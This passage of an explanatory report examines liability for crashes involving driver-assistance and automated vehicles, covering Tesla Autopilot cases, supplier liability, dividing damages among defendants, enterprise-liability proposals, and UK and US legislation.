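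Business groups filed in support of Tesla on the same day in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers need not warn of obvious risks, such as driving while distracted. It adds that emergency braking for objects outside the lane would raise the risk of false braking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the court could still change or overturn the verdict.

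### Trials that Tesla won and suits that it settled

Tesla won two earlier trials in California. In one, Justine Hsu sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract, saying Autopilot had steered her Model S into the center median of a city street. A Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in April 2023 (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*). Jurors told Reuters that distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car was not driverless (CarExpert). *Hsu* resembles the survey's first situation because the jurors relied on warnings that Tesla gave before the crash.

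The second trial concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a California freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Lawyers for the survivors blamed a manufacturing defect in Autopilot. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune (2023)). The jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The case fits none of the four situations because the jury ruled on how the car was built, not on how Lee responded to warnings.

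*Benavides* differed from both in ways that probably helped the victims. Nobody disputed that Autopilot had been on, at least until the last seconds, and the claim concerned its design and warnings rather than a flaw in one car. Benavides Leon and Angulo were also bystanders who had received no warning and misused nothing, whereas Hsu had to persuade jurors that she should recover despite warnings addressed to her. Three trials are too few to say which difference mattered most.

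No jury appears to have decided an Autopilot case in 2026, because Tesla settled. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its more advanced driver-assistance system. In September, Tesla settled another lawsuit, over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in 2023, and avoided a trial about Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

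None of these cases depended on how a driver responded to a takeover alert. The survey's third and fourth situations assume that the car alerts the driver, but a person using a driver-assistance system is supposed to notice trouble without an alert. Alerts matter more at SAE level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road until the car issues one. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) describes the first level 3 system announced for sale to the US public, from Mercedes. It worked only on Nevada freeways, in good weather and daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Lawsuits over slow or panicked takeovers may not have had time to arise.

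### Did Tesla's marketing encourage drivers to trust the car too much?

Overtrust also falls outside the four situations. A driver may hear every warning and still discount it because the company's advertising suggests otherwise. In a Tesla commercial that predated McGee's purchase of his car, the person in the driver's seat was said to be "only there for legal reasons". NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

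The link to McGee is weak, however. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims about the car, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online, including one that showed people driving a Tesla without using their hands. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, blamed his confusion about Autopilot but acknowledged that she had no empirical data that the name confused users.

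Misleading advertising may give buyers a better claim than bystanders. Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim in *Benavides* because Tesla did not owe the victims the direct duty such a claim requires, according to the law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman. In the fire-truck case, where the driver died and his brother was a passenger, another judge let a misrepresentation claim proceed in May 2025 and found the name "Autopilot" misleading. That account comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

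### Should courts judge the driver and the car together?

Robertson argues that a driver and a driver-assistance system do the driving together, so courts should judge the combination instead of asking separately whether the car was defective and whether the human was careless. The system is meant to handle routine driving while the human handles surprises, but the better the system is at the routine, the less attention drivers pay and the more slowly they react to surprises. Robertson borrows the phrase "ironies of automation" for this effect. She also criticizes marketing that exaggerates what a system can do, for which she borrows the term "autonowashing."

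She thinks existing law already allows courts to share responsibility in this way, usually by holding the manufacturer liable and reducing the award to reflect the driver's carelessness. She also wants courts to consider regular software updates, and encourages customers to sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company overstates what its system can do. Companies could then be held liable for exaggeration before anyone gets hurt.

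Manufacturers reply that the driver agreed to supervise. SAE tells users of driver-assistance systems that "you are driving" even with their feet off the pedals, and a Tesla displays a message to keep hands on the wheel each time its driver turns on automatic steering. Tesla adds that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts will lead companies to leave such features out. This argument would be stronger if there had been evidence, when Robertson wrote, that partial automation makes driving safer, but there was none yet.

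The manufacturers' argument is strongest against a driver who sues over their own injuries, as Hsu did. It is weaker against a pedestrian, who never agreed to anything. Even then, the driver's promise is a good reason to give the driver a large share of the blame, but a jury can't determine how large from Robertson's approach.

One of her tests is which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply, and in *Benavides* the answer depends on the period considered. The victims' own expert accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. But over the previous three months, Tesla had a record of 23 strikeouts and could have kept him from using Autopilot.

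## How is the cost divided, and should another scheme replace product liability?

An automated car contains parts and software from many companies, so a victim who can prove a defect may be able to sue several of them. A court then has to decide which are liable, how much each pays, and who bears the shortfall if one of them is bankrupt.

### When is a supplier liable?

Crane and colleagues take the main rule for suppliers from the third Restatement. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into the car, and the integration made the car defective and caused the harm. A laser sensor with a cracked lens would come under the first rule. A working sensor mounted where it can't see cyclists would come under the second, but only if the supplier had helped decide where it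 went. If suppliers were liable for integration they took no part in, each would need its own experts to second-guess the carmaker, which usually knows far more about the whole vehicle.

A supplier that follows the carmaker's specifications is normally not liable unless the specifications were obviously dangerous. Delphi relied on this defense after ignition switches it made for General Motors caused at least 13 deaths. Its chief executive told Congress that GM had knowingly approved a design with less torque than the original target. The defense is weaker for a company that writes the specification itself, as a developer of driving software may well do.

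Some courts use a different test, from *Verge v. Ford* (1978). Ford had built a truck chassis, which a company called Leach turned into a garbage truck. The truck backed into a man, who argued that it should have had a back-up alarm. The court asked at what stage the trade usually installed such alarms, at what stage installation was most practical, and which company knew more about the safety problem. The court cleared Ford because many uses of the chassis needed no alarm and Leach knew more about garbage trucks. Crane and colleagues think the test could suit a carmaker that sells an unfinished vehicle to a technology company, which adds the driving system.

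Standard-setting bodies can face claims too, usually for negligence, but victims often struggle to prove that a standard caused their injury.

Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss by signing an indemnity contract, in which one promises to reimburse the other. Most US courts enforce the promise if the wording is clear. The contract doesn't change the victim's rights, and the promise is worthless if the company that made it is insolvent. Carmakers have traditionally dictated these terms to suppliers, but Crane and colleagues report that software suppliers have been better at capping their liability and limiting their warranties. A carmaker could therefore pay for a software supplier's coding error and recover little of the money.

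### Dividing a $1 million award

In most states the judge or jury gives each party a percentage of responsibility, based on its conduct and how strongly that conduct contributed to the injury. States differ in how they use the percentages.

In an invented example, a victim wins $800,000 for economic losses such as medical bills and $200,000 for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 million. The jury holds the car's manufacturer 30 percent responsible, a software supplier 50 percent and another driver 20 percent. The supplier is insolvent. The table covers the case where the other driver can pay their share.

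| Rule | Most the manufacturer owes the victim | Manufacturer's cost after the driver pays | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Nothing |
| Several liability | $300,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, with the insolvent share reallocated | $600,000 | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Joint and several only for parties at or above 50 percent | $300,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
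| Joint and several for economic losses only | $860,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |

Under reallocation, the two solvent parties split the supplier's $500,000 in proportion to their percentages, so the manufacturer owes another $300,000 and the driver another $200,000. Under the last rule, the manufacturer owes all $800,000 of the economic losses plus 30 percent of the rest.

The assumption about the driver is generous, since many drivers carry far less than $200,000 of liability insurance. If the driver paid nothing, the manufacturer would pay the full $1 million under joint and several liability, while the victim would receive only $300,000 under several liability.

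The hybrid rules also have problems. Thresholds range from 10 to 60 percent, and Crane and colleagues found no logical or policy argument for any particular figure. A threshold also makes victims gamble on how many parties to sue. Suing more may reduce the victim's own share of responsibility, but suing fewer makes it more likely that one of them will cross the threshold. The rule based on type of loss favors high earners because lost income is an economic loss, and they have more income to lose.

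If one defendant settles, states differ on how much to deduct from what the others owe. Suppose the driver settles for $100,000 before trial. The court might deduct that $100,000, an equal one-third share of the award ($333,333), or the driver's 20 percent share ($200,000). The Restatement prefers the last method.

Crane and colleagues describe the law of three states. California normally makes defendants jointly liable only for economic losses, but by their account it keeps full joint and several liability in strict product liability cases, so the manufacturer in the example could owe $1 million there. Michigan uses several liability, so the same manufacturer would owe $300,000. Michigan also caps noneconomic damages in product cases, according to the survey at $280,000, or $500,000 for death or permanent loss of a vital bodily function. The state adjusts these caps for inflation.

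New York combines two of the rules. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, but for noneconomic losses only if they are more than 50 percent responsible. Crane and colleagues add that defendants in product cases are always jointly liable. That looks too broad, because New York's civil practice rules make this exception only where the victim can't bring the manufacturer into court. On that narrower reading, the manufacturer in the example would owe up to $860,000 in New York.

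### The alternatives in the survey

Crane, Logue and Pilz mention several alternatives to product liability without recommending any of them for crashes in general. One is for companies to accept liability voluntarily, as Volvo, Google and Mercedes said in October 2015 that they would. They say a low-speed collision between a Google car and a bus in February 2016 was "a small test" of Google's statement. They also say carmakers, suppliers and software companies might someday agree by contract to cover all crashes involving their technology.

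A company's public promise to accept liability is a weak substitute for a legal rule. Volvo's promise covered only crashes in autonomous mode, so the parties could dispute whether such a promise applies in a case like *Benavides*, where Autopilot shut itself off just before impact. A company can also withdraw a promise about future cars when it becomes expensive.

Another possibility is a statutory scheme like workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. Crane and colleagues didn't expect such a scheme soon, but they thought private insurers could cover it. They reasoned that these insurers already cover workers' compensation, which pays out more than a scheme for automated vehicles conceivably would.

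Crane, Logue and Pilz discuss liability caps and public reinsurance mostly for other purposes. A cap might persuade private companies to build roadside equipment, as when Missouri capped liability for the private partner in a bridge project. The government might also backstop insurers of the network connected cars would use, because a cyberattack on it could be as costly and unpredictable as terrorism. The three warn in a footnote that setting any cap means weighing the investment it attracts against the weaker incentive to manage risk.

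### Logue's case for enterprise liability

Logue, who co-wrote the survey, later went much further. *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* (Logue 2019), an article available from the Cato Institute, proposes that enterprise liability replace driver negligence claims, no-fault insurance and product liability for cars. Anyone who suffered injury or property damage in a crash could claim from the vehicle's manufacturer, and would have to show only that the harm "arose out of the use of" the vehicle. The scheme would cover every car sold after the law took effect, including cars that people drive.

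Logue concedes that negligence rules could work in theory. If courts weighed costs and benefits accurately, a manufacturer would make every safety improvement worth its price, because that would be cheaper than paying for the crashes. Drivers would take care to avoid the losses that remained. He gives three main reasons to doubt that this happens:

1. Courts make mistakes. A manufacturer may spend too much on features that impress juries, or too little if courts accept whatever the industry usually does.
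2. Drivers don't know the liability rules, misjudge the risks and pass much of the cost to insurers.
3. Even a well-designed car, carefully driven, will sometimes crash. A manufacturer that wasn't negligent doesn't pay for those crashes, so their cost is missing from the car's price and people may buy too many cars.

Insurance partly helps with the second problem, because car insurers can now track braking, speed and mileage and set premiums accordingly. But they cover only a fraction of crash losses. Much of the rest falls on taxpayers or on health and disability insurers, who don't adjust their premiums for how someone drives.

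Logue argues that if manufacturers were liable for the whole economic loss, they would have reason to involve car insurers. A manufacturer might sell a car and its insurance together, or lease the car and take it back from a driver who became uninsurable. Contracts could divide the cost among companies in the supply chain, as long as no company was left with a share it couldn't pay. Compensation would probably exclude pain and suffering.

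Covering all cars is the most attractive part of the proposal. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary car causes $6,000 of economic loss in crashes over its life and a driverless one causes $2,000. If manufacturers add those amounts to their prices, the ordinary car's price rises by $4,000 more than the driverless car's. This would address Bryant Walker Smith's worry that safer automated cars will look more expensive than ordinary ones.

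The proposal is not yet worked out in detail. When cars from two manufacturers collide, both companies fit its description of who pays, and the article has no rule for dividing the cost between them. Logue leaves open how long a manufacturer would stay responsible for an aging car, what would happen to cars sold before the law took effect, and how poorer families would afford higher prices. He also says empirical research would be needed to learn whether the deterrence benefits are real.

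Logue returned to the subject in March 2026 with a more general theory. His *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems if three conditions hold. First, the company must be the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and it must respond to liability. Second, consumers must be largely impossible to deter, because of cognitive biases and because their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky products. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable, which requires losses to be mostly independent of one another.

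Logue thinks injuries from automated vehicles, medical AI and robots meet all three conditions. Bad financial advice doesn't meet the third, because a market crash hurts everyone at once. An AI adviser would end up insuring outcomes it can't control. For physical injuries, Logue outlines a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims, a schedule would set benefits for financial and other losses, and victims would lose their state tort claims for the harms covered. Even without a statute, he says, courts could use the conditions to move gradually toward enterprise liability.

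The third condition is the least likely to hold for cars. Ordinary crashes are independent of one another, but a bad software update or a hack could affect a whole fleet in a day.

### Abraham and Rabin's version

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford proposed a narrower and much more detailed scheme called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. It would cover only SAE level 4 and 5 vehicles and would start when they made up about 25 percent of all registered vehicles. Until then, existing tort law would continue to apply.

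That could take a long time. In a 2018 forecast they cite, such vehicles make up 40 to 60 percent of the fleet in the 2050s.

Abraham and Rabin mainly argue that the idea of a defect will stop being useful. Claims about inadequate takeover warnings disappear when nobody has to take over. Design claims would turn into expensive arguments between experts over obscure pieces of code, some of which companies would try to protect as trade secrets. If most manufacturers use similar software, the victim may find no reasonable alternative design to point to, and a system that keeps learning won't stay the same for long. Abraham and Rabin also reject Mark Geistfeld's twice-as-safe standard as too easy to satisfy. They point out that a chainsaw guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

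Under their scheme, assessments on manufacturers would pay for a fund offering:

- medical expenses without a limit, apart from small deductibles and copayments
- up to $1 million for lost wages
- up to $500,000 for noneconomic losses from certain lasting injuries
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who dies

Ordinary insurance would handle property damage. Victims would give up most tort claims, even those for failed brakes, but could still sue third parties such as hackers and seek punitive damages where state law allowed them. The fund wouldn't cover injuries caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install an update.

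This would spare victims the large cost of proving a defect. In a 1986 RAND study that Abraham and Rabin cite, injured people received only 52 percent of the money spent on car-accident litigation. But a later RAND study found that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs only from 33 to 26 percent, so the savings may be modest.

Collisions between automated and ordinary cars are the hardest case for such a scheme. Abraham and Rabin consider three ways to compensate people in the ordinary car: keep their tort claims, let them claim from the fund, or require them to buy their own insurance. Access to the fund would give manufacturers the strongest reason to design cars that avoid careless human drivers, but it would also make manufacturers pay for some of those drivers' mistakes. That cost could be substantial, since Waymo's robotaxis were seldom the main contributor to the crashes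 in the insurers' study. Abraham and Rabin suggest excluding extreme cases, such as a drunk driver hitting a nearly stationary automated car. Courts or officials would then have to judge fault again, at least in cases that might qualify for exclusion.

### Driver care, cost and innovation

If manufacturers pay for every crash, drivers may take less care. Abraham and Rabin largely avoid this problem by covering only vehicles whose occupants do little or no driving. Logue can't, because his proposal also covers human drivers. He replies that tort law influences them very little today and that insurers could influence them more. That's plausible, but it depends on manufacturers and insurers making arrangements that nobody has tried on this scale. It would be safer to test his proposal first on cars that drive themselves.

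The objection about cost seems harder to answer. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict enterprise liability would duplicate insurance that many victims already have. Suppose it gave each buyer $50 worth of added safety but added $80 of overlapping insurance to the car's price. Each buyer would be $30 worse off, despite the reduction in injuries. Logue partly concedes the point, saying that health care almost certainly costs more through car insurers than through ordinary health insurers. Abraham and Rabin would let health insurers and employers recover from the fund what they had paid. This would stop victims from collecting twice, but it wouldn't remove the cost of running two systems.

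Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their argument gives reason to expect that companies will be able to buy cover, but it doesn't settle Geistfeld's question of whether the cover is worth its price.

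Some scholars fear that even ordinary product liability will slow the development of automated cars. Abraham and Rabin reply that the likely profits are too large for liability to deter many companies, and that steady payments into a fund are easier to plan for than unpredictable verdicts. Logue expects his scheme to bring driverless cars sooner, provided they are safer. Both replies seem more convincing for large companies than for a small developer, which might struggle to pay its share before it had any profits.

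*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that no new scheme is needed because negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools for dealing with harm from self-driving cars. It accepts, though, that fault may be hard to assign for some machine behavior when nobody can find a single design flaw. A compensation scheme would help most in those cases.

### What lawmakers have done

Britain has separated compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect, but the insurer may have to in order to recover its money. If it can't, the insurer bears the loss and eventually passes it on to the people who pay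 premiums. This helps victims almost as much as enterprise liability would, while putting less pressure on manufacturers.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers to regulators for how a vehicle drives itself. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for many driving offenses committed while the system is in control. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that policymakers clearly define similar roles for other AI-controlled machines.

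Michigan adopted a narrower rule in December 2016, after Crane and colleagues had written most of the survey. A manufacturer that runs an on-demand network of automated vehicles under the state's program must assume liability for each incident in which the driving system is in control and at fault. Someone still has to show that the system was at fault. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), statutes in other states vary and leave gaps, and courts will decide liability case by case under general tort or contract principles.

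Both Logue's 2026 scheme and Abraham and Rabin's would need a federal statute that overrides state tort law. Existing federal law blocks far fewer state claims. One federal statute requires a state's safety standard to be identical to any federal standard covering the same aspect of a car's performance, but it also says that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from common-law liability.

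The Supreme Court has ruled in two cases on whether the same federal standard blocked a lawsuit against a carmaker. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it ruled 5–4 that a victim could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag. Regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, and the lawsuit would have frustrated that purpose. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court unanimously allowed a claim that Mazda should have installed a different type of seat belt. The standard also gave manufacturers that choice, but preserving it was not an important federal aim.

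If a future NHTSA standard for automated driving set only a minimum braking performance, a victim could probably still argue that a reasonable design would have stopped sooner. If the standard deliberately let manufacturers choose between cameras and lidar so that both could develop, a claim that a car should have had lidar might fail.
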